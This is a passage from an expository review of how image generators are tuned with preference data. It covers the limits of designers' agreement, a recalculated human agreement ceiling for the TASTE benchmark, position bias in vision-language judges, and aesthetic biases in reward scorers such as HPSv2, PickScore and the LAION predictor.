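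The researchers started with 25,096 photographs from HPDv3, the dataset used to train the HPSv3 scorer, and kept 512 pairs. They first trained the generator to favour the photographs over its own outputs, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's HPSv3 score from 10.0 to 12.8, while training on 851,000 human-labelled pairs raised it only to 10.8.

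This comparison is biased in favour of the photographs. HPSv3 was trained in a way that favours pictures from that very collection, and PickScore, another of the measures, was used to select the 512 pairs. On UnifiedReward, which was not used in the selection, the two methods scored almost the same, at 3.46 and 3.47. Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare outputs for 60 prompts. For anime and for concept art, the majority preferred the new model to the original on 11 of 15 prompts each. They preferred it to the model trained on human-labelled pairs on 9 and 10 of 15, which is close to chance.

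The method also still depends on human judgement, because photographers took and chose these pictures, and the people who built HPDv3 filtered them for aesthetic quality. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with AI-generated pictures that were popular on the website Civitai, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six automatic measures than it had with the photographs. Either it matters more that people picked the examples than that the examples are real photographs, or the measures give higher scores to images that look like popular AI art, or both.

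Chen and colleagues argue that learned rewards also narrow a generator's style. In their comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, models trained on such rewards had higher preference scores but more uniform styles, as judged by a benchmark's stylisation score, which measures variety only indirectly. The problem may not be confined to preference rewards, since Zhang and Liu's model produced pale pictures after training with an object detector as its reward. After Chen and colleagues trained a Flow-GRPO model further on their photograph pairs, the lighting and colours in their examples became more natural and varied.

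Photographs are a poor guide to non-photographic work such as logos. The generator also learns little about composition from the pairs, because redrawing one region doesn't change the layout. The pairs mostly show it the kind of local damage that Stable Diffusion 1.5 causes, and a current generator may no longer make those mistakes.

### Small collections chosen with care

Meta had earlier used selected photographs more directly. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on 2,000. Automatic filters, including one based on "likes", reduced billions of candidates to 200,000. Annotators without special training cut these to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography chose the final 2,000. If a specialist spent a minute on each of the 20,000, the work would take about 333 hours and cost $30,000 at the TASTE designers'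 rate.

On one set of prompts, people found the fine-tuned Emu model's picture more appealing 82.9% of the time and the original model's 15.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 of the 2,000 chosen images produced most of the improvement. Against SDXL, then a leading open generator, Emu won 24.8% of comparisons before fine-tuning, 60.3% with 100 images and 67.0% with all 2,000.

Dai and colleagues think so few images are enough because the original model could already produce beautiful pictures and only needed steering towards them. Zhang and Liu found something similar for counts and colours. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation implies a limit. If the original model never properly learned to draw an object, 2,000 beautiful photographs of other things won't teach it to.

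In *Training AI to Paint with Code*, the designer Narreddi (2026) used his own ratings as part of a reward. He and two colleagues trained a language model to write programs that paint watercolour flowers. Their first reward combined nine signals, including several scores from AI judges for qualities such as technique and depth. The reward levelled off at about 0.65, and every painting became the same flat flower with five rounded petals. Five of the scores were highly correlated with one another (0.85 to 0.95).

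Narreddi then sorted 1,664 generated paintings into "love", "okay" and "nope", which would take under five hours at ten seconds each. He chose 581 of them as references, 117 from the "love" group. A judge model compared each new painting with two references drawn at random. The share of comparisons the new painting won made up 60% of the new reward, and HPSv3 made up another 30%. The reward passed 0.65 three times faster than before and kept rising. But the same score on the old and new rewards does not mean the same quality, so the reward curves alone can't show that the paintings got better.

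His taste also affected the reward indirectly, because the judge model compared each new painting with ones selected using his ratings. If Narreddi loved a painting for a quality the judge couldn't detect, a new painting without that quality could still beat it. He describes training a small reward model on the ratings as the next step, which the project did not reach.

### One taste or many

People also preferred Emu to SDXL on prompts for sketches, cartoons and other stylised pictures, in 75.5% to 81.7% of comparisons. Some of what the specialists looked for, such as a clear subject and a balanced composition, evidently helps in many styles. Other parts of their guidelines reflect a particular taste for vivid colours and strong contrast, and against pictures in which one colour dominates. A photographer who works in muted tones would have chosen a different 2,000 images, and Dai and colleagues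 call the selection subjective and culturally dependent.

The results therefore support only the claim that a few hundred hours of judgement, or even a few hours, can move a generator towards one chosen look that it can already produce. Each further look might require as little judgement, but pooling the sets would create the clash of tastes that Castello Branco described. The generator would therefore need a separate version for each look or some way to identify which look a user wants.

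These cases also leave open how much judgement it takes to pick out the good pictures within a chosen look. Emu's first 100 images added 35.5 percentage points to its win rate against SDXL, and the next 1,900 added 6.7. Ordinary annotators judged those comparisons, so the later images may have improved the model little, or in ways that only a photographer would notice. Photographers could help settle this by comparing the 100-image version with the 2,000-image version.

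## How far experts agree with each other and how far machines agree with them

A reward model trained on designers' choices can only learn what those choices have in common. If designers mostly disagree, collecting more of their judgements may add little, however good each designer is. Designers' agreement with one another is also the benchmark for machine judges. A machine that agrees with designers on 60% of pairs is as good as any of them if they agree with one another on 60%, but poor if they agree on 90%.

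### Ten designers and nine criteria

In TASTE, published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues asked two groups of five designers to judge designs made by FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. The designers didn't know which generator had made which design. One group read briefs that described a style, and judged overall preference, mood and tone, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other read briefs that described a layout, and judged overall preference, whether the colours and positions matched the brief, and whether the requested text appeared correctly.

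Each designer's choices between pairs gave a ranking of the four designs. To compare two designers' rankings, Zhu and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / 6

Here C is the number of pairs that both designers put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Four designs make six pairs. If one designer ranks the designs 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2, they disagree about two pairs, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0.

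The average tau (τ) ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for correct text. The share of pairs that two designers put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so they agreed on 55% of pairs for colour harmony and 61% for correct text, compared with 50% by chance. On all nine criteria, Zhu and colleagues found patterns that random rankings would almost never produce. The agreement is therefore real, but one designer's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

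For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew groups of five people and four items from older collections. The average tau was 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for people rating films, and 0.30 for annotators ranking photograph-like pictures from the HPSv2 test set. Designers therefore agree about designs roughly as much as the public agrees about food and films. The higher figure for the pictures may partly reflect larger differences in quality between the older generators that made them.

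The designers disagreed about more than taste. They also marked each picture for content the prompt had not asked for, as none, minor or major. One designer marked 3% of pictures as major and another marked 26%. Agreement on these marks was slightly lower than on the rankings. Most of the disagreements were between none and minor, which suggests that the designers had different thresholds for what counted as minor.

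### A weak shared order or rival camps

Low agreement among designers can mean that they all lean towards the same ranking, with some individual variation, or that they belong to camps with incompatible tastes. Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these apart by looking for cycles in the majority's choices.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one designer ranks three designs A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Such cycles are rare when experts share an order, but can be common when they split into rival camps. If five people ranked four designs at random, their majority preferences would contain a cycle for about 21% of prompts. In TASTE, the rate was lower on all nine criteria, between 6% and 15%,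 and on four of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak order, which each of them varies, and do not fall into camps. Their test is good evidence against three or more evenly matched camps, but weaker evidence against two. If three designers always favour spare layouts and two always favour rich ones, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. TASTE rules out two camps with exactly opposite orders, because they would give a negative tau, but two camps that share part of their order could give the low positive tau and few cycles that TASTE found.

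Each designer's choices were also consistent. In the released data, no designer's comparisons contained a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, although random choices between four designs would avoid one only 37.5% of the time. However, the designers saw the same four designs in quick succession and may have remembered what they had just chosen.

### Nine machine judges on the same designs

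Zhu and colleagues then tested how often nine existing systems picked the design that most of the five designers preferred. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Six open vision-language models prompted as judges had accuracies from 0.509 to 0.539. The other three systems were scorers. HPSv2.1 reached 0.543, PickScore reached 0.522, and an aesthetic scorer from LAION, which doesn't read the prompt, reached 0.499.

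The paper tested no closed frontier model, so its statement that current off-the-shelf systems fail regardless of type is broader than its evidence. Other tests are little help in predicting how such a model would do, because their results are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro was ten points ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B at predicting which pictures Meta's annotators preferred, but far behind it on the aesthetic questions in SQUARE-Bench.

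The table shows how far the designers agreed with each other alongside the results for HPSv2.1, the most accurate of the nine systems. The last two columns are not quite comparable, because a majority of five is easier to predict than one person's choice.

| Criterion | Tau between designers | Pairs on which two designers agree | Pairs on which HPSv2.1 matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text correct | 0.22 | 61% | 53% |
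| Positions match the brief | 0.18 | 59% | 52% |
| Overall preference, layout briefs | 0.16 | 58% | 58% |
| Overall preference, style briefs | 0.16 | 58% | 56% |
| Mood and tone | 0.15 | 57% | 59% |
| Colours match the brief | 0.14 | 57% | 54% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.13 | 56% | 49% |
| Typographic craft | 0.12 | 56% | 50% |
| Colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% | 57% |

Each figure for HPSv2.1 is based on 480 pairs and could easily be off by two or three points. Even so, the model does best on overall preference, mood and colour harmony, which are close to the general appeal it was trained to predict. It does no better than guessing on visual hierarchy and typographic craft, which designers learn as part of their trade.

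### How position bias pulls accuracy towards chance

Zhu and colleagues had every vision-language model judge each pair in both orders. They counted a pair as half right if the model chose the same position both times. Let b be the share of pairs on which the verdict follows position, and c the accuracy on the remaining pairs. Then

accuracy = 0.5b + (1 − b)c

For Qwen3-VL-4B, b is 0.775 and c is 0.630, so the accuracy is 0.3875 + 0.225 × 0.630, or 0.529. The model commits to a design on only 22.5% of the pairs, and it agrees with the designers on 63% of those.

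| Judge | Share following position (b) | Accuracy on the rest (c) | Accuracy by the formula | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.526 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.679 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.868 | 0.656 | 0.521 | 0.509 |

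The formula comes within 0.003 of the reported accuracy for every judge except Kimi-VL. The judges with less bias are also less accurate on the pairs they do decide, so overall accuracy stays almost the same. Removing the bias therefore might not raise each judge to its figure in the third column. Zhu and colleagues lean towards the view that it would, describing the main problem as calibration rather than perception.

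Results from the three Qwen models suggest why. The largest decides 53.7% of pairs and the smallest 22.5%. If the largest is right 63% of the time on the pairs that the smallest also decides, it must be right only about 52% of the time on the others. On this assumption, the largest model is mostly guessing from the content in cases where the smallest habitually chooses one side. The bias would then arise because the models can't detect a difference within the pair, so correcting it would not help much.

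### Recalculating the human ceiling

Zhu and colleagues also trained their own small model on the designers' choices. It has a frozen vision-language encoder and a small network that compares the two designs directly. The model matched the majority on 61.1% of validation pairs. They describe this as approaching the ceiling of 74.1% set by a single designer, though it is still 13 points lower.

An agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy a predictor can be expected to reach when the human judges disagree. Zhu and colleagues define it as one designer's accuracy in predicting the majority vote of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote counts toward the majority that designer is supposed to predict. On a pair that splits three to two, the formula gives an accuracy of 60% even if all five designers chose by tossing a coin.

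With five coin-tossers, 6.25% of pairs would be unanimous, 31.25% would split four to one and 62.5% would split three to two. The formula would then give

0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.6875

Most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.741 would therefore appear even if the designers shared no preferences. Zhu and colleagues give 0.625 as the figure for random raters, but that is the share of cases in which random raters would split three to two.

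A proper comparison leaves out the designer's own vote and scores each of the five designers against the majority of the other four. When all five agree on a pair, every designer scores 1. When they split four to one, the four in the majority each score 1 and the fifth scores 0, so the average is 4/5, or 0.8. When they split three to two, removing one of the three leaves a two-to-two tie, which counts as half. Removing one of the two leaves a three-to-one majority against that designer, who scores 0. The average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 0.3.

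| Split of the five votes | Share of pairs in TASTE | Score with own vote counted | Score against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four to one | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three to two | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The last figure is 0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3. Random choices would score exactly 0.5 by this method, as they should.

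The trained model's score of 0.611 is slightly above what one designer scores against the other four. The comparison is inexact because the model had to predict the majority of five designers, which is steadier than a majority of four. Against that majority of five, a sixth designer would score an estimated 0.61 or so, if the share of designers who prefer a given design varies from pair to pair along a smooth, symmetrical curve (a beta distribution). When fitted to the designers' average agreement, this curve reproduces the three reported splits to within half a percentage point.

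On this measure, the trained model has reached the level of a single designer. Existing systems also look better than they did against 0.741, since HPSv2.1 is about 7 points behind a sixth designer rather than 20. On colour harmony, by the same estimate, another designer would score 58%, and HPSv2.1 scores 57%. The gap is wider on correct text, a quality any careful reader can check. Another designer would score an estimated 66%, while the best of the nine systems, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores 57%.

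Matching one designer is a low standard, however, because one designer is a poor guide to what the majority will choose. A machine could learn to predict the majority's choice better than any single designer can. By the same estimate, a machine that always picked the design most designers prefer would score about 0.76, because some panels of five would happen to vote the other way. The trained model's score is less than halfway from guessing to 0.76.

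It was also only slightly more accurate when all five designers agreed, getting 65% of unanimous pairs right and 60% of those that split three to two. A model that had learned the designers' shared taste should do far better on unanimous pairs. An earlier version, which scored each design separately, got 68% of unanimous pairs right but only 56% of the close ones, so the improvement came almost entirely from pairs where the majority choice is partly luck. The 0.611 score is also the best of several configurations, and the others reached at most 0.586, so some of the lead may disappear in a new test.

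### Where professionals agree

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) studied which aspects of creative work professionals agree about. Twenty-eight people from Contra's network made 5,940 comparisons and 5,940 ratings, and wrote 3,675 explanations. They judged advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop applications at three stages of work, from first ideas to final corrections. They rated every output from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

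The professionals agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. They tended to agree when text was illegible or the visual hierarchy was broken. Once outputs were technically sound, the rankings depended more on personal taste. One advertising image from Flux 2 Pro received visual appeal scores from 1 to 4. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

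Agreement also changed as the work progressed. Hopkins and colleagues measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and averages 0.2 when five people rank at random. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 at the ideas stage to 0.44 and then 0.55. Later prompts asked for specific corrections, and the share of comments mentioning typography rose from 3% to about 34%. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 to 0.29 and ended at 0.33. By then all four models produced acceptable pages, and the models' ratings no longer differed significantly.

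The second premise of the argument for a limit is that only experts can tell better from worse as outputs improve. The landing page results suggest that experts, too, may lose their shared standard once the obvious faults are gone. For advertising images, by contrast, agreement rose when the task had narrow, checkable requirements. Only five people judged each of these two fields, on six prompts per stage, so both trends are uncertain.

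Hopkins and colleagues attribute disagreement about visual appeal to legitimate differences in taste. They advise developers to make models reliable where professionals agree and steerable where they don't. They all work for Contra, which benefits if developers accept that one expert's verdict is not enough. Low agreement could also come from inattention, and we can't tell which from their agreement figures alone, although the written explanations often describe a definite preference.

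### Twenty people judging the same screens

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, provide better evidence about individuals, because all twenty of their judges compared the same 600 pairs. The designs were mobile screens that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written as code, so these were not pictures from an image generator. Two judges agreed on an average of 62.4% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha corrects this for chance, on the same scale as kappa:

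α = (0.624 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.25

The judges agreed most often on forms (72% of pairs) and least often on screens such as camera interfaces and login pages (54% to 57%).

The judges' level of expertise is uncertain. The original paper describes them as professional designers with at least a year's experience. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same numbers of judges and pairs and the same agreement figures, but describes the judges as ranging from students with one introductory design course to people whose jobs involve design. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between beginners and professionals.

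Peng and colleagues trained scoring models to predict each judge's choices. A model trained on 360 of a judge's own comparisons was right 60.2% of the time. A model trained on all 7,200 comparisons from the twenty judges was right 57.5% of the time, and cutting that pooled set to 360 lowered accuracy only to 56.7%. Replacing 360 pooled comparisons with 360 of the judge's own therefore raised accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 0.8 points from using all 7,200.

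This is the most direct evidence that individuals have tastes a common reward model misses, but it doesn't show that a model trained on pooled preferences could do no better. The published figures imply that an individual's choice matched the majority's on about 70% of comparisons. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore have beaten both trained models by a wide margin, without any information about the individual.

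The follow-up supports this. To predict a new person's choices, Peng and colleagues looked up visually similar pairs and combined the other nineteen people's votes on them. These predictions were right 61.1% of the time, slightly more often than those of the models trained on individuals in the first study. Asking the new person eight questions, and giving more weight to the votes of people with similar answers, raised accuracy only to 62.1%, so nearly all of the accuracy came from preferences people had in common.

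Twelve new users also compared freshly generated screens. The personalised method won 60% of its comparisons, while a vision-language judge that had read each user's written description of their tastes won 51%. But the experiment didn't test the personalised method without the eight answers, so its advantage may have come mainly from the pooled votes.

In the first study, GPT-5, without any examples, correctly predicted judges' individual choices 57.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.7%. Another judge's choice would have been a correct prediction 62.4% of the time, so GPT-5, a leading closed model of 2025, was about five points less accurate than another judge, at least on these screens.

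### Noise or taste

Disagreement may be noise from slips or tiredness, which averages out as more labels are collected. It may also be a lasting difference in taste, of the kind Castello Branco described, and collecting more labels won't remove that.

Suppose 65 of every 100 votes favour poster A over poster B. If every designer slightly prefers A but chooses carelessly, a majority vote among five designers picks A 76% of the time, and a majority vote among 25 picks it 94% of the time. With enough votes, a developer learns what every designer would say on reflection. If instead 65% of designers always prefer A and 35% always prefer B, the votes look the same and the majority settles on A just as quickly, but a generator that learns to make posters like A will still disappoint about a third of designers.

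To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to show each person the same pair again some weeks later. TASTE and DesignPref record only one choice per person for each pair. In the follow-up to DesignPref, thirteen of the judges looked again at 106 closely contested pairs and kept 92.7% of their choices. This may not reflect settled taste, because they could see their earlier answers and may have preferred to defend them.

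The reasons those judges wrote are more informative. Peng and colleagues split the prompts randomly into halves and checked whether each person gave similar reasons in both. Whether someone stressed readability or polish was highly consistent between the halves (a correlation of 0.92), as was whether they preferred simple or complete screens (0.84). Preferences for light or dark colours were less consistent (0.53). People may repeat favourite phrases without applying them consistently, but the pattern is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

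There is also evidence that some of the disagreement is noise. In DesignPref, three quarters of the choices were "better" rather than "much better", and these weaker choices matched the majority 67% of the time, compared with 78% for the strong ones. TASTE did not allow ties, so designers who had no preference between two flyers still had to pick one. Peng and colleagues noticed judges changing their minds while deciding.

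Experts can also change their minds over longer periods. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate written business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These shifts cannot come from disagreement between experts, which Lin and colleagues argue often reflects legitimate diversity. The test may have been very small, since the percentages are all multiples of one eighth, and results for business proposals may not carry over to images or video.

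Researchers who accept the second explanation have begun to give each user a separate reward. *Personalized Preference Fine tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator to adapt to a new user from a few examples. *PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) describes a user's taste as a mixture of several basic types. If tastes do fall into a few types, a developer needs enough experts to learn each type and a few choices from each user to recognise it, which is much less work than learning every user's taste from scratch.

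### Whether designers supply the missing signal

If most disagreement is noise, designers share a standard, but each judgement is only weak evidence of it. Developers would then need more judgements than the designers' skill suggests, which strengthens the premise that expert judgement is too scarce or costly. They wouldn't need 25 opinions on each pair, though, because a reward model can average over similar pairs. If most disagreement reflects differences in taste, there is no single expert standard to learn, and more experts would help only a developer who has decided whose taste to follow.

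The evidence supports a weak common preference among experts, with lasting individual differences on top of it. Experts seem to agree most on questions that need the least expertise. TASTE's designers agreed most about whether the requested text was correct and things were in the right place, which ordinary annotators can usually check. They agreed much less about typographic craft and colour harmony, where one would expect their training to show. Five professionals' votes are therefore a weak signal of any special knowledge they have of these matters. The low agreement doesn't prove that they lack such knowledge, since the four generators' designs may have differed little in craft.

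The best evidence that designers' judgements add something comes from comparing the two kinds of trained scorer. HPSv2.1, trained on more than 640,000 general preferences, scored 0.543 on TASTE, while the small model, trained on at most 21,600 designers' comparisons, scored 0.611. But the small model's training designs were of the same kind as those in the test and came from the same four generators. It may have learned what people in general like about current designs, or which generator's style tends to win.

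A control group of people without design training, judging the same pairs, would help distinguish between these explanations, but neither TASTE nor DesignPref included one. If a model trained on that group's choices predicted the designers' majority as well as a model trained on the designers' choices, the gain would come from newer and more relevant examples, which developers can buy from almost anyone. If it did worse, the difference would measure what the designers' knowledge adds.

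## Systematic biases of automatic judges

When designers disagree through carelessness, averaging more votes brings the result closer to the judgement they share. Averaging more scores from an automatic judge likewise cancels its random errors, since some are too high and others too low. A bias is an error in a constant direction, such as scoring every bright picture slightly too high, so it remains however many pictures the judge scores.

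One can write a judge's score as

s = q + b·x + e

Suppose an automatic judge's score is the picture's quality, plus 0.5 points if the lighting is bright, which should not count, plus a random error. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Given one bright and one dim picture of equal quality, this judge scores the bright one higher 57% of the time, which is hard to tell from guessing. But if it scores 100 bright and 100 dim pictures, all of equal quality, the bright set has the higher average 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning adds up the effects of many thousands of scores, so a bias too weak to notice in single scores can still determine what a generator learns.

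Developers can offset position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A bias towards vivid colour is harder to remove, because vivid colour sometimes improves a picture.

### Brightness, composition and colour

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, compared scorers' biases in inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture to fit a prompt. For each prompt, they generated 16 candidates, had nine public scorers rate them, and paired each scorer's highest- and lowest-rated candidates. They used these pairs to train two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4 then rated the results for bright lighting, intricate composition and vivid colour.

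| Model trained | Scorer that chose the pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Average of all nine | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Average of all nine | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

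The order is the same in every column, and a second judge, Qwen3-VL, gave the same order with mostly smaller gaps. With FLUX.1 Fill, the differences are about a point or less. The judges rated pictures from trained generators, so the ratings reflect the generator and the training as well as the scorer.

To find where the scorers' biases came from, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs of pictures from each scorer's training data. In HPDv2, which HPSv2 was trained on, the pictures people chose scored higher than the rejected ones by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, which PickScore was trained on, the gaps were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. HPSv2 therefore seems to have learned its bias from the choices of the people who voted in HPDv2. Those voters may have preferred vivid pictures, or the better generators in the dataset may have produced more vivid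 ones.

Yuan and colleagues also describe PickScore as biased the opposite way, towards dim lighting, simple composition and muted colour. The Pick-a-Pic choices are close to neutral on all three features, so they don't show this bias. Generators trained on PickScore's pairs made plainer pictures than those trained on HPSv2's, but the published comparison omits the generators' ratings before training, so it doesn't show whether training on PickScore's pairs made their pictures plainer.

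HPSv2 and PickScore moved BrushNet's colours more than ten points apart, but a developer who checked only how often they agreed with people would consider them interchangeable. On 500 inpainting pairs, HPSv2 matched volunteers' choices 82% of the time and PickScore 80%.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the nine scorers' ranks, since their scores are on different scales. A candidate ranked first by one scorer and eleventh by another has a mean rank of 6, so it loses to a candidate ranked fourth and fifth, which has a mean of 4.5. A picture therefore does badly if it ranks high only because of one scorer's quirk.

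GPT-4 also rated overall quality out of 100. On the BrushBench test, BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2's pairs, 82.7 on PickScore's and 82.2 on the average's. FLUX.1 Fill scored 83.9 before training, 84.7 after training on HPSv2's pairs, 84.2 on PickScore's and 84.6 on the average's. PickScore's pairs worked better for BrushNet, which already produces vibrant pictures, and HPSv2's worked better for FLUX.1 Fill, which produces plain ones. The average came close to the better of the two both times, so a developer could use it without knowing which scorer suits the generator.

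Averaging scorers cancels their biases only when those biases point in different directions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 and many other scorers share some biases, which a refined version of their average amplified. They responded by giving more weight to CLIPScore and a similar model, which were trained to match images with text, without preference data. They also got higher ratings from GPT-4 by weighting each scorer according to how highly GPT-4 had rated that scorer's earlier results, but this test is circular because GPT-4's ratings were used both to set the weights and to judge the outcome.

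### Pictures with more in them than the prompt

Another possible leaning comes from how scorers compare pictures with text. A short prompt leaves out most of what a good picture contains. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, argue that scorers built on CLIP or BLIP treat this extra content as a poorer match. They split the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v; t), and the rest, I(v | t), which includes texture and atmosphere. They then approximate the CLIP score as

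CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √[I(t) · (I(v; t) + I(v | t))]

Suppose the prompt "a fox in snow" contains 4 units of information, and two pictures both convey all 4. A plain picture with 1 extra unit scores 4/√(4 × 5), or 0.89. A picture with falling light, tracks and a treeline has 12 extra units and scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is an analogy that only suggests how the penalty could arise.

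Ba and colleagues built a dataset to measure this bias. They started with 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, each with one picture a user had chosen and one the user had rejected. A language model expanded each prompt, and recent generators produced a third, more detailed picture from the longer text. The dataset ranks the detailed picture first because of how it was made. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each scorer reproduced this ranking.

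| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | Detailed above chosen | Detailed above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| Ba and colleagues' scorer | 66.4 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP performs close to chance when comparing the detailed picture with the chosen one, and ImageReward does only slightly better. But HPSv2 and PickScore rank the detailed picture first in more than 70% of cases. They may still undervalue detail, but they don't usually penalize it.

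The proposed replacement has two parts. The image-contained-text (ICT) score measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture and stops rising once the match is good enough. For the chosen and rejected pictures, the training target is

C = min(CLIP / θ, 1)

where θ is a threshold. If θ were 0.3, a CLIP score of 0.24 would give 0.8, and any score of 0.3 or more would give 1. The rejected picture's target cannot exceed the chosen picture's. The detailed picture always gets 1, so extra content costs it nothing. The second part, the high-preference (HP) score, looks only at the picture. It learns to put the detailed picture above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, by a set margin each time. The final score is the product of the two, so among pictures that fully match the prompt, the HP score decides.

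Averaged over the three columns, this scorer reaches 88.8%, compared with 79.0% for PickScore. The whole gain comes from pairs that include a detailed picture. On the pairs that users judged, it scores eight points lower than PickScore, which has an advantage there because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic choices. The 100% is also suspicious, because the detailed pictures came from newer generators than most of the others, and a scorer could get every such pair right by recognising the newer generators' look. That ability would not help in post-training, where every picture in a group comes from the same generator.

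The HP score may also replace a bias against detail with a bias towards it. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't account for a user's request for a bare layout with one line of text.

### The taste in an aesthetic score

Ba and colleagues used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor to check pictures from a generator trained on their scores. This same predictor did no better than chance on the designers' choices in TASTE. It rates a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt, and developers have used it to select training images, including those for early versions of Stable Diffusion.

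In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran this predictor on about 330,000 existing works of art, so the training of a generator could not have affected the results. The first collection was 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high-quality images, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Islamic or Egyptian work reached 6.5.

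Taylor and colleagues read this as a preference for western and Japanese art, but the museum's figures don't separate the effect of culture from that of medium. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department, 4.29. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. All these departments hold many physical objects, and, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects from any culture.

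The second collection, 81,444 works from the online encyclopaedia WikiArt, gives a fairer comparison of styles because it consists mainly of paintings. Nearly 12% of the cityscapes scored 6.5 or more, while none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 scored above 6.5, compared with one of the 762 by Pablo Picasso.

The predictor's training data helps explain this. About 60% of the images came from DPChallenge, an English-language photography competition site, and were rated by its members. Another 34% were generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were logos and similar images rated by 18 volunteers. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the design and the mix of data largely by his own taste.

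The competition photographs had about 210 ratings each, so chance had little effect on their averages. More votes from the same site would have made the predictor match those photographers' taste more closely, but would not have improved its judgement of abstract painting. Training on the mean alone also discarded useful information about disagreement. The researchers who collected the photographs found that those with the most divided ratings tended to be unconventional, for example in their photographic technique.

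### Requests that average taste rejects

An automatic judge's bias towards popular taste does most harm when a user asks for something else. *Position*, a paper by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that reward models encode an average taste, while users sometimes want what that taste rejects, such as blur, clashing colours or a frightened face. A reward model may then score a picture that follows the request below one that does not. The paper concludes that developers should not align generators to a single standard of beauty that can override the user's instructions.

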